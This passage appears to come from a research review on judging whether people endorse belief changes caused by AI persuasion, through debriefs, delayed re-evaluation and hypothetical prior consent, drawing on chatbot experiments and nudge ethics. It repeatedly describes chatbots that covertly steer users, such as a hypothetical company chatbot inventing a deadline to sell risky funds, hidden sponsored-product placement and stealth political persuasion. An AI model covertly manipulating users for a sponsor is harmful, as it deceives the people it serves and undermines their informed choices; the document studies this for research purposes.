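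The second result is that the chatbot that used neutral descriptions barely influenced anyone, yet people still gave up books after the debrief. With this chatbot, 26.8% of participants picked a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected from random choice. Only about a third of participants kept their books, so the placement can account for perhaps 2 kept books per 100 participants, but the keep rate fell by 3.2 points after the debrief. The numbers are small and the estimates rough, but they suggest that some people gave up a book they would have chosen without any steering. If so, they were responding to the disclosure, and their switch doesn't show that the chatbot had changed what they wanted.

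The dollar also limits what we can learn from the choice. Most people took the cash the first time, so they had no book to give up. And keeping a book is weak evidence that a reader approves of how the chatbot sold it.

### Beliefs that outlast their basis

People can keep a belief after learning how it was produced without standing by it. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. The researchers then explained that they had set the scores in advance, without regard to performance. Students who had received high scores still rated their ability more highly than students who had received low ones.

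This is usually called belief perseverance. It probably happens because people look for explanations of what they have heard, and keep those explanations after the original evidence is discredited. A student with a high score might decide that she has always been good at reading people. When she learns that the score was false, she has no particular reason to doubt this explanation, even though she would never have thought of it without the score.

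In a second experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave some students a fuller debrief that described perseverance and warned that the false impression might linger. This removed most of the effect. Students given the shorter debrief had therefore kept a false impression that they would probably have given up with a better explanation, so it is hard to say they endorsed it.

Telling people that an AI writing assistant is biased may not undo its effect on their attitudes. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments, with more than 2,500 people in total, in which participants wrote about a social or political issue while an assistant suggested how to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them didn't notice the slant. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote, and debriefed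 others after they had written but before measuring their attitudes. Neither the warning nor the debriefing detectably reduced the shift.

This experiment measured the attitude itself after a debrief, and participants appeared to stand by the change. But the information in the suggestions didn't fully explain the shift, so they hadn't simply read good arguments and accepted them. Writing sentences in favour of a position may have made it feel like their own. If so, telling them about the slant would have given them little to correct, because they would have remembered writing the reasons themselves.

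Whether a belief *should* survive a debrief depends on what supported it. The fake scores were the only evidence the students had about their ability at the task, and the debrief removed it. But a chatbot's arguments can be sound no matter why it makes them. If Ruth's chatbot gave her accurate figures for long-term returns, the company's instruction is a reason to check them and to look for what the chatbot left out, but not a reason to think them false.

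Experiments on conspiracy theories show that an AI's arguments are important to whether it changes people's beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested how well an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories under several sets of instructions. When researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by an average of 9.1 points, not detectably less than with the standard version. An AI that was told to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, but not to persuade, did about as well. Only an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was less effective.

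Those participants knew in advance that the AI wanted to change their minds, and it changed them anyway. By contrast, the live warnings in the experiment by Smith and colleagues cut the belief shift by 78%, but those warnings did much more than disclose an intent to persuade. They named a tactic, highlighted the words that carried it and suggested whose interests it served. Participants could take them as evidence against the advice itself, whereas knowing that someone wants to persuade you with facts gives you little reason to reject the facts. In the opposite case, where an AI had argued *for* a conspiracy theory, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that later corrections reversed the AI's effect.

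A debrief that reveals only a motive therefore tests something different from one that rebuts the arguments. If Ruth keeps her belief after learning the motive, she may have no reason to think that the arguments were bad. Keeping it after a rebuttal would be more surprising, and would suggest either that she has other grounds for the belief or that it has persisted without any.

### When there is little change to judge

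Most of these experiments produced their shifts in a single session in which participants had to keep talking about the chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

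Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The headline results cover only attitudes, so they don't show how participants felt about the covert argument.

Even a careful debrief would have been hard to interpret here. Participants in the covert group could object strongly to what the chatbot had done, but their attitudes had barely changed on average, so there was almost no change to stand by or reject. Someone who said "it didn't affect me" might well be correct. Attitudes changed a good deal in the openly persuasive conversation, but those participants already knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so they would have learned little from a debrief about its intent.

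Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. If covert influence is weak in ordinary use, people answering a debrief will mostly be judging the secrecy, so researchers shouldn't count an angry answer as evidence that someone regrets a changed belief. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a large shift on a subject that people do bring to chatbots, such as their own savings.

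### Why answers after a debrief can mislead

Participants may tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. If a researcher explains that a chatbot was manipulative and then asks whether its advice was biased, participants can probably tell which answer is expected. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, bias ratings rose by 0.98 among people who had received no warning, and some of that rise could be simple agreement with the debrief. Ratings rose by only 0.30 in the warned group, whose members had already rated the advice as fairly biased and had less to learn. Real stakes help, though people may be willing to give up a dollar to appear consistent or agreeable.

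Anger at the deception can also turn people against the belief. Ruth might lower her rating because she wants nothing more to do with the company. Salvi and colleagues attribute the drop they found to reactance, the urge to push back when people feel that someone is trying to control them. But part of any drop may be sensible. Once people know that an adviser had a reason to mislead them, they should trust its unsupported claims less, and that alone could lead them to give a lower rating for accuracy.

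Researchers could test this with chatbots that have hidden prosocial aims, like those of Shen and colleagues. Telling people about such an aim reveals the same secrecy but gives them little reason to suspect that the advice harmed them. If their ratings fell as far as they did for a harmful aim, resentment of the secrecy would be the likelier explanation. If the ratings fell much less, people would seem to be responding to what the aim implied about the advice.

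The reveal may also reduce trust in other AI systems. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who had seen no warnings rated AI assistants in general as less honest about their intentions after the reveal (4.52) than before the study (5.03). They also rated assistants' advice as slightly less useful and competent (5.26 to 5.04) and felt less comfortable acting on it without checking (3.29 to 2.99). Only their view of whether assistants have users' best interests in mind hardly changed (4.60 to 4.54). The first ratings came before the conversation, so the reveal may not account for all of these declines.

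Eagerness to please and anger should both make people look less attached to a change than they are, but pride should make them look more attached. It's embarrassing to admit that a chatbot talked you into something, particularly a few minutes after you said you would act on its advice. It's easier to claim you would have reached the same view anyway. People who do this may be entirely sincere, since in choice-blindness experiments many people defend a choice that the experimenter has secretly swapped for another. There is no reason to expect the errors from pride to cancel out those from eagerness to please and anger.

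Another difficulty is that researchers who compare people's judgments before and after a disclosure can't reverse the order, because people can't unlearn what they were told. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants had two conversations with a chatbot before learning that it could access their heart rate and pupil size, and two more afterwards. If people in a study like this judge the later conversations differently, the cause could be the disclosure, tiredness or boredom. A second group that had four conversations without any disclosure would help to separate these explanations. Comparing earlier conversations with later ones also doesn't show how people would reassess the same conversation.

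The contents of the debrief may matter more than any of this. Ruth's answer could depend on whether the researcher tells her that the chatbot "had a goal", that a company paid it to sell risky funds, that the deadline it mentioned was false, or that people in the same experiment moved by 15 points on average. The average might be the most useful to her, because she can't easily tell how much the conversation changed her view. The debriefs in these experiments differed. Smith and colleagues revealed the aim and the use of tactics, and Salvi and colleagues also identified the sponsored products. In the 1975 experiment, whether students kept a false impression depended on how fully the researchers explained it.

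Researchers could measure this dependence by randomly assigning participants to different debriefs after the same conversation. One group might learn only the aim, another the aim and the tactics, and a third might also get corrections to every false claim. Each group would then rate the belief, the advice and the influence separately. If people like Ruth answered similarly in all three groups, it would be reasonable to treat their answers as their considered view of the change. If the answers depended heavily on the debrief, a report that "60% stood by their new belief" would need to include the debrief's text.

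## Does approval or regret appear only later?

People who answer questions right after a debrief may still be angry or embarrassed, and they haven't had time to act on what the AI told them. In a delayed re-evaluation, researchers wait and ask again.

### What can change during the wait

A week after the debrief, Ruth's anger at the company will probably have cooled, and she may have looked up the fund's fees or asked her sister about the fund. In a year, she will know whether it has made money. With time, she could become better able to judge the chatbot's influence than she was a few minutes after hearing about it.

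A delay can also make her judgment worse. She may remember only vaguely what the chatbot said. If she bought the fund, she has a motive to think well of the advice, because otherwise she has to admit a mistake. And if she has spent years planning her retirement around the fund and making friends on an investing forum, she might approve of the view that led to all this because so much now depends on it, whatever she thinks of the reasons for it.

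Waiting helps partly because people see the consequences of their choices, and researchers can study this effect without a long delay. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people a simulated shopping task. Each person had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. The researchers had trained one chatbot on simulated customers' judgments of the conversation alone. After deciding whether to buy, people who used this chatbot rated its service 3.74 out of 5 on average. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and the average rating fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64%.

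A second chatbot had learned from judgments that simulated customers made after seeing an outcome. Its ratings barely changed (3.69 before people saw the real result and 3.71 after), and its regret rate was 23%. The two chatbots had almost the same ratings before the result, so immediate satisfaction did not show which one people would later regret using more often.

Consequences are most useful when they show clearly whether the advice was right. In this task, that depended on a single fact, whether the screen had 8K resolution. But Ruth's fund could lose money in its first year even if buying it was sensible, or do well even if the chatbot's arguments were terrible.

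### Rating a chatbot's answers again two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied real delays in everyday use. Eight people installed a browser extension called BITE for two weeks and used chatbots as they normally would. The extension collected ratings in four steps:

1. A language model checked whether a conversation fell under one of nine topics, such as shopping, travel or homework.
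2. If it did, a pop-up invited the person to rate the chatbot's answer on five-point scales for qualities such as clarity, accuracy and trustworthiness.
3. The extension then scanned the person's Gmail for a message on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. After travel advice, this might be a booking confirmation.
4. When it found a match, it displayed the original exchange and asked whether the conversation had influenced the person's decision, and whether they would now rate it differently.

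An email like this suggests that someone may have acted on the advice, but doesn't prove it. The extension captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them had both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Homework was the topic of 69% of the captured conversations. The ratings changed as follows.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
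| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Trust was the only quality with a statistically significant change, and its p-value was just below the usual threshold of .05. A standard correction for testing five qualities would require a p-value of about .01 or lower.

The p-values are also odd. Clarity fell in all 29 conversations where it changed. If those conversations were independent and rises and falls were equally likely, all 29 would go the same way about once in 270 million times, yet the p-value is .068. The statistical test used here gives that value when only four numbers change and all four fall, so the researchers may have averaged each person's ratings first. Averaging would be reasonable, because one person's conversations aren't independent of each other, but the results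 would then depend on eight people at most.

The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, had to turn to YouTube when the instructions got confusing, and was disappointed by the meal. (This conversation wasn't among those rated through BITE.) Another confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then heard from one of them that it no longer applied. Some reassessments were more favorable, such as that of a participant who read several papers after discussing a school project and then raised the chatbot's scores for relevance and accuracy.

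Gebreegziabher and colleagues attribute the revised ratings to checking and to revisiting the original context, not to the passage of time alone. The interviews fit this explanation, but the study had no comparison group to test it. High first ratings have more room to fall than to rise, and asking people whether they would now rate something differently encourages them to change their rating. The questions may also have changed how people thought about chatbots. The participant with the recipe said the repeated surveys made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed, and became more sceptical of its praise.

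The missing ratings are a larger problem. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations with two ratings, or 45%. The true share for all 182 conversations could be anywhere from 18%, if trust would have fallen in none of the other 111, to 79%, if it would have fallen in all of them. The conversations without a second rating probably also differ from the rest, because the extension asked for one only when a related email arrived. Someone who dismissed the advice immediately may never have received such an email.

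Longer studies also lose participants, and it's hard to guess how this biases the results. People who regret following an AI's advice might avoid a survey that reminds them of it, or they might be glad of the chance to complain. Researchers can check whether those who drop out gave different ratings at the start, but that won't detect regret that developed afterwards. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If 60% of 71 independent people approve of a change, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 34 points for a sample of eight.

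Even a large version of this study would only partly measure endorsement, because people rated the chatbot's answers and not their own changed beliefs.

### Why a lasting shift isn't an endorsed one

It's easier to find out whether a belief shift lasts than whether people approve of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, in which language models tried to change participants' views on political issues. In a follow-up one month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If Ruth's 15-point shift faded at this rate, her rating would drop from 52 to about 43.

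These figures include only people who answered both times. Participants also received a debrief at the end of the first session, so any change that remained had lasted through both the debrief and a month of ordinary life. We can't infer from this that people endorsed the part of the change that lasted or rejected the part that faded.

Someone may keep a new view because they checked the arguments and found them good. But they may also keep it because they haven't thought about the subject since, or because they remember the conclusion but not where it came from. They may even keep an impression based on false evidence, as the students with fake scores did.

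The part of the shift that vanished is just as ambiguous. Some people may have looked into the issue and decided that the model was wrong. Others may have forgotten the arguments. Still others may never have changed their minds, and only moved their answers a little towards the model's position out of politeness. The average also doesn't show who kept the shift. Two in five people could have kept all of it while the rest kept none, or everyone could have kept two-fifths.

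Researchers could separate forgetting from rejection by showing a random half of participants their old conversation at the follow-up, along with corrections to any false claims. If their ratings rose again, many of them had probably forgotten arguments they still found persuasive. If the ratings stayed where they were, rejection would be more likely. The researchers would still have to ask people whether they were glad to have changed their minds.

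### Regret about time on social media

People sometimes express regret about AI influence without a researcher asking, as in some of the Claude conversations that *Who's in Charge?* examined. The closest systematic evidence from daily life comes from social media, where algorithms choose much of what people see and researchers have asked users what they regret.

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) followed 17 Android users for a week. When participants opened an app during a sampled session, they said why. At 8 p.m. each day, they looked through screenshots of their sessions and rated how much they regretted each one. The researchers waited until evening partly to avoid interrupting people, and partly because regret involves comparing what happened with what might have happened, which can take thought. Participants most regretted sessions they had started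 without a goal. Within social media apps, they most regretted viewing recommended posts and comments.

In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) had 21 participants rate a total of 1,445 sessions, each within an hour of finishing. Regret depended far more on whether people had spent longer than they intended than on how long they had spent. People who answered later within that hour reported neither more nor less regret, but the study can't show whether regret changes over days.

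Neither study asked people to rate the same session twice, so neither shows whether regret appears only later. When regret appears may depend on what people regret. Guo and colleagues cite Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that people feel more regret in the short term about things they did, and in the long term about things they failed to do. If Ruth buys the fund, she might regret it next month, but if the chatbot talks her out of investing, she might not regret it until she retires. A month-long study would be more likely to detect regret about something people did than about something they failed to do.

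Even at the time, people's behaviour can differ from what they approve of. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for 806 users, along with the latest tweets from accounts they followed, and asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet users rated its selections only slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political selections lower (by 0.18).

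People's stated preferences aren't necessarily wiser than their actions, though. When Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less hostility, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts, and they blamed the algorithm for the difference. All 20 were selected because a survey had already found this gap in their preferences, so the interviews can't show how common it is. Their explanation is also convenient, since it puts the fault on the algorithm rather than on them.

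Regret about a changed belief differs from regret about social media because people may not know that their opinion has changed. They usually know that they have just spent an hour scrolling, even if they misjudge the time.

### People forget what they used to think

In a 1973 experiment described in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues, including whether to bus children to different schools to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students took part in a discussion designed to change their minds about busing. When the researchers asked what they had originally thought, many remembered their old view as closer to their new one than it had been.

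Misremembering one's earlier views is a serious problem for delayed re-evaluation. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth after six months whether she is glad that the chatbot changed her view of investing. If she thinks she has always been fairly open to risk, she may answer that the chatbot didn't change her view. She might be happy with her current opinion, but she can't approve or disapprove of a change she doesn't know about.

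The same error could affect the social media findings. Ahmed and colleagues asked people after each session how the time they had spent compared with the time they had intended to spend. Someone who regretted a session might wrongly remember having meant to stop sooner, which would make the link between regret and broken intentions appear stronger than it is. Guo and colleagues avoided this by recording people's reasons for opening an app when they opened it.

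Researchers can fix this by recording people's old views and showing them to those people later. A number alone may not be enough, because Ruth might not remember why she answered 37. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to explain their opinion in writing before they talked to the model, and a follow-up could show participants what they wrote. Seeing an old answer could also make people want to appear consistent with it, so researchers should show it to a random half of participants and compare the two groups.

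### How long to wait, and whom to compare

The right delay depends on what people need to find out. Two days may be enough to test a recipe or check a workplace policy, and a week gives anger more time to fade. Asking after a month shows whether people still hold a view after weeks of ordinary life, but by then they may remember little of the conversation. For a decision like Ruth's, the most informative consequences could take years to appear. A reasonable schedule is to ask immediately, after about a week, after a month, and again once there is a meaningful outcome. Because repeated questions can influence the answers, some participants should get only the later questions.

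Researchers also need to know how much people's approval would have changed anyway. People may cool towards any advice after a month, honest or not. One solution is to assign some participants at random to a chatbot with no hidden aim, which openly makes an accurate case for the same view. Pilot tests could check that both chatbots shift beliefs by about the same amount on average. Both groups would then get a full account of how their chatbot worked and answer the same questions on the same dates. If $E$ is a group's average approval in the early survey and $L$ is its average in the later one, the extra change in the group with the hidden aim is

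$$(L_{\text{hidden}} - E_{\text{hidden}}) - (L_{\text{open}} - E_{\text{open}})$$

Suppose approval falls from 5.0 to 4.2 in the hidden-aim group and from 5.1 to 4.8 in the openly persuaded group. Researchers should expect a fall of 0.3 points when people look back on open persuasion, so only 0.5 of the hidden-aim group's 0.8-point fall is specific to the hidden-aim conversations.

A third group could receive the later information straight away, much as Liang and colleagues revealed whether a product met the shopper's requirement. If Ruth saw the fund's fees and an independent review on the first day and reached the same judgment as people who waited a month, the information would matter more than the wait. When an outcome depends on luck, researchers could ask for a judgment just before and just after the result. If Ruth approved of the chatbot's influence the day before the market crashed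 and regretted it the day after, the researchers would know the crash had changed her mind.

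## Would people have agreed to the influence beforehand?

When people judge an influence after a debrief, or a year later, it may already have affected how they judge. Asking whether they would have agreed beforehand, which is called hypothetical prior consent, avoids this. Before the conversation, Ruth has no purchase to defend, and the chatbot can't yet have changed the standards she judges by. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice later approved of the influence on her diet, but she would have refused it at the start.

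### Asking Ruth, or asking people like her

The strongest evidence of prior consent is actual consent, where someone tells Ruth what the chatbot will do and she agrees. Alice gave something like this when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food. Ruth might also consent to a technique, such as arguing with her or appealing to her emotions, before she knows what the chatbot will argue for. Imputed consent is the weakest evidence, because nobody has asked Ruth. A researcher infers from her values, or from what similar people say, that she would have agreed.

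Researchers can't easily ask people to consent to an influence while hiding its aim. If Smith and colleagues had described the chatbot's aim on their consent form, participants would have known it. One way around this is to randomly assign half the participants to talk to the chatbot and the other half to read an accurate description of what it does and say whether they would agree to the conversation. If 30% of the readers agree, roughly 30% of the people who talked to the chatbot would probably have agreed too. But researchers couldn't tell which 30%, so they couldn't say whether Ruth would have agreed.

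### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

The debate about whether to trust people's earlier or later judgments is most developed in work on nudges. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options, such as a reminder or a default that applies unless they opt out. In their book *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein said they wanted nudges to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

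Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, accepts that the standard in his title is ambiguous about when people do the judging. Often the timing makes no difference. Edna, a professor, has been meaning to join her university's pension plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets finally get him to quit. Edna had a clear goal and Ted had a problem with self-control, but both would have welcomed the nudge beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

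Other cases are harder to judge. Jonathan likes talking on the phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings changes his mind, after which he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings fail the test if only his earlier preference counts, and pass if only his later one does. Mary has no earlier preference to consult. She is equally content with a cheap health plan or an expensive one, whichever is her default.

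Sunstein answers that the standard still rules out any nudge that leaves people unhappy with the result. When people would be happy with either of two results, he would look directly at their welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. He admits that approving of a nudge because it changed what people want isn't entirely comforting, and he quotes the end of *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

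The economist Robert Sugden thinks the problem is more basic. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, is unsure whether to have an operation and follows his doctor's advice, whichever way the doctor presents it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be happy afterwards. In a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) asks what happens if Thomas looks at a medical website just before surgery and finds the opposite emphasis. Thomas may then wish he had chosen differently. If his judgment depends on how someone presents the facts, we can't use it to decide how the doctor should present them.

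Sugden argues that to get around this, Thaler and Sunstein need to assume that people have stable underlying preferences, which their mistakes and biases obscure. He thinks this assumption has no basis in psychology. Sunstein replies that many people have goals they fail to reach because they are inattentive or lack information. The two agree about cases like Edna's, so their disagreement is partly about how common such cases are.

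Sugden's argument also applies to judgments people make beforehand. Ruth might refuse the chatbot's advice after reading about a market crash, and accept it after hearing a colleague boast about his returns. The chatbot wouldn't be influencing her in either case, but other things would. Researchers could test for this by describing the same conversation to two groups, emphasizing the possible gains to one and the possible losses to the other. If the groups agreed to it at very different rates, neither rate would be a good guide to what people like Ruth wanted.

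### Do people approve of the technique or of its goal?

Researchers have asked many people what they think of nudges in general. In *Do Europeans like nudges?*, Reisch and Sunstein (2016) asked 7,079 people in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the UK whether they approved or disapproved of 15 hypothetical policies. The table shows the lowest and highest national approval rates for five of them.

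| Policy | Lowest approval | Highest approval |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie labels in chain restaurants | 63% (Denmark) | 86% (Italy) |
| Green energy by default, with an opt-out | 55% (Denmark) | 74% (Italy) |
| Carbon charge on air tickets by default, with an opt-out | 18% (Hungary) | 46% (UK) |
| €50 donation to the Red Cross by default, with an opt-out | 14% (Denmark) | 48% (Italy) |
| Subliminal cinema adverts against smoking and overeating | 25% (Denmark) | 54% (Italy) |

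The green energy, air ticket and Red Cross policies all use an opt-out default. In every country, most people approved of the green energy default, but most rejected the other two. Knowing that Europeans generally accept defaults is therefore not enough to predict which ones they will accept. Reisch and Sunstein think people object when a government takes their money without their explicit agreement, even for a good cause.

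Approval of a nudge also depends on whose goal it serves. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) described five nudges to 462 American adults, pairing each nudge at random with a liberal goal, such as getting more poor families to claim food assistance, or a conservative one, such as getting more high earners to claim tax breaks. They then asked participants to set the example aside and judge the technique in general.

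Participants didn't manage to put the politics of the examples aside. People who were very liberal rated the same nudges 0.62 standard deviations higher with liberal examples than with conservative ones. Very conservative people rated them 0.26 standard deviations higher with conservative examples. In another experiment, 355 people read about automatic enrolment in pension plans and learned that either the Bush or the Obama administration had enforced the law behind it. Liberals preferred the nudge when it was linked to Obama, and conservatives preferred it when it was linked to Bush. Tannenbaum and colleagues found the same pattern among 107 senior officials and 48 mayors, although the evidence from the mayors was weaker (p = .079). When the researchers removed the political cues from the first two experiments, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges about equally.

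A survey asking whether chatbots may use emotional appeals would probably have the same problem. People might say yes if they pictured a chatbot helping a smoker quit, and no if they pictured one selling risky funds. To reduce this bias, researchers could show everyone several examples with opposing goals, as Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest. Researchers could also vary who runs the chatbot. *Trusting nudges*, by Reisch et al., reports later surveys in five countries in which people who trusted public institutions more were also more likely to approve of nudges. A company that people distrust might get much lower approval for the same technique.

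Even a well-designed survey of this kind asks people to judge a policy for everyone, and Sugden points out that approving of such a policy isn't the same as wanting to be nudged. People may think that nudges are good for others and accept the minor inconvenience to themselves. Sunstein offers some evidence that people want help for themselves. About 70% of roughly 200 people he surveyed online said they had some issue with self-control. Sugden finds this unconvincing because the question covered any issue, large or small, and nudged people towards agreeing by beginning with "Many people believe".

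He would rather see how many people choose to restrain themselves when offered the chance. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that let them lock themselves out of their accounts, and people locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users. This may mean that few gamblers want this kind of help, or that those who need it most don't press the button. But everyone who pressed it actually consented in advance to a specific limit on their own behaviour.

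People may also be bad at predicting how an influence will feel. *And How Would That Make You Feel?* reports three studies in which people predicted their reactions to hypothetical situations. Those who imagined facing a default expected to have less autonomy and to be less satisfied with their choice than those who imagined an open attempt to persuade them. If Ruth turned down a conversation because she expected to feel pushed around, and then had it and didn't feel that way, her refusal would have been based on a wrong prediction.

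### Does telling people in advance spoil the effect?

One reason not to ask people beforehand is that an influence might stop working once they know about it. *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with advance directives, documents in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they were dying and couldn't speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, and the paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027. They filled in a hypothetical directive covering five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Each participant was randomly given a form with boxes already ticked either for comfort or for prolonging life.

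Some participants learned about the defaults before they started, and others only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in a second form that had no answers ticked in advance. The table shows the average share of answers that favoured comfort across the five treatments.

| When people answered | Comfort default | Prolong-life default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without knowing about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
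| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Again, after learning about it later | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning removed about two-fifths of the effect. Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the rest remained, but with a warning the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of all five treatments. Even without a warning, the default had no detectable effect on the more general choice of whether to prioritise comfort or a longer life. More than three-quarters of people chose comfort whichever box was pre-ticked, probably because they already had a firm view.

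Later experiments mostly suggest that disclosing a nudge does little to weaken its effect. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that, on average, transparent nudges changed behaviour more than covert ones. But 88% of the results concerned defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) also challenges, on methodological grounds, the common conclusion that transparency makes no difference.

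Defaults may be unusual because people can read them as advice. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which a default for choosing university courses worked better when students learned that the university administration had set it. Loewenstein and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their own experiment by telling participants that other people had received the opposite default. They suggest that the first form may have changed how people thought about the choice, or that people may have been too lazy to reconsider or may have wanted to be consistent.

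None of these explanations requires people to have agreed to the default. Loewenstein and colleagues told participants about the default but didn't ask whether they accepted it. If a default still works after a warning, people may not mind it, or they may be unable to fully resist it.

The results weaken the excuse that asking first would stop the influence from working. AI can also persuade people who have had advance notice, as it did in *Just the Facts*. An AI that relies on good evidence can probably ask for consent and lose little of its persuasive effect. Ruth's chatbot would lose more if it had to tell her in advance that it would invent a deadline.

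### Agreeing to become someone with different values

We have the least reason to trust people's earlier judgment when an influence changes what they care about. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences can both teach us something we couldn't have learned without them and change our point of view (summarised in Villiger 2024, a survey also called *Transformative Experience*). Becoming a parent is the standard example. People who haven't had a child don't know what it will be like for them, and having one may change how much they value their free time.

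If Paul is right, people can't properly assess such a change beforehand. Asking them afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that people's own judgment gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because they might be happy with whatever they chose.

Most conversations with chatbots aren't transformative, and a 15-point shift in one belief surely isn't. But the change might be transformative in the version of Ruth's case where the chatbot steers her for months until she cares mainly about returns. She would have refused this beforehand, but afterwards she doesn't mind. It isn't obvious that her earlier objection should override her later view, or that her later acceptance excuses what the company did.

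Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that it isn't enough to require approval both before and after the influence. He imagines someone who expects to love being a parent, and who would like a child-free life almost as much. If they adopt a child, they will come to value their life much less, but they will still prefer it to a child-free one. They would approve of a nudge towards parenthood both before and after, even though it would leave them with a life they hardly value.

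Pettigrew's solution is for people to decide on behalf of all their past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a value to each possible life, and the person making the decision takes a weighted average:

$$U(\text{life}) = w_{\text{now}}\,u_{\text{now}}(\text{life}) + w_{\text{later}}\,u_{\text{later}}(\text{life})$$

Here $u$ is how much a self values the life, and $w$ is the weight that self gets. The weights add up to 1. In the example above, suppose the current self values parenthood at 128 and the child-free life at 120, but the future parent will value parenthood at only 12. Suppose also that the person's values won't change if they stay child-free. If the current self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and the child-free life scores 120. The nudge towards parenthood fails, which seems right.

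The same method can support a change that people would refuse today. Pettigrew's other example is someone who values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, well above the 12 for a child-free life. Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge this person to adopt, provided that the person would also approve afterwards, using the same kind of weighted average.

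That result depends very little on the weights. Parenthood still comes out ahead if the future self gets only 4% of the weight, because 0.96 × 8 + 0.04 × 128 is 12.8. An influence that makes people enthusiastic enough about their new life will therefore pass unless they give their future self almost no weight. That would be worrying in a test for AI companions, because a developer could pass it by making users extremely attached.

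Pettigrew's account partly protects against this. People may give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. The weights must also be their own. If they haven't chosen any, he thinks anyone who wants to influence them needs strong evidence of which weights they would choose. Otherwise a government, or perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, would be shaping their goals for them. He admits this evidence is hard to get. Getting it would be even harder for an experimenter, who would also need to put the values of Ruth's present and future selves on a common scale.

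### What prior consent can't settle

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about autonomy). In 1973, he argued against John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you own a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know its value. On Tuesday you discover it's worth far more. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that you would have agreed on Monday.

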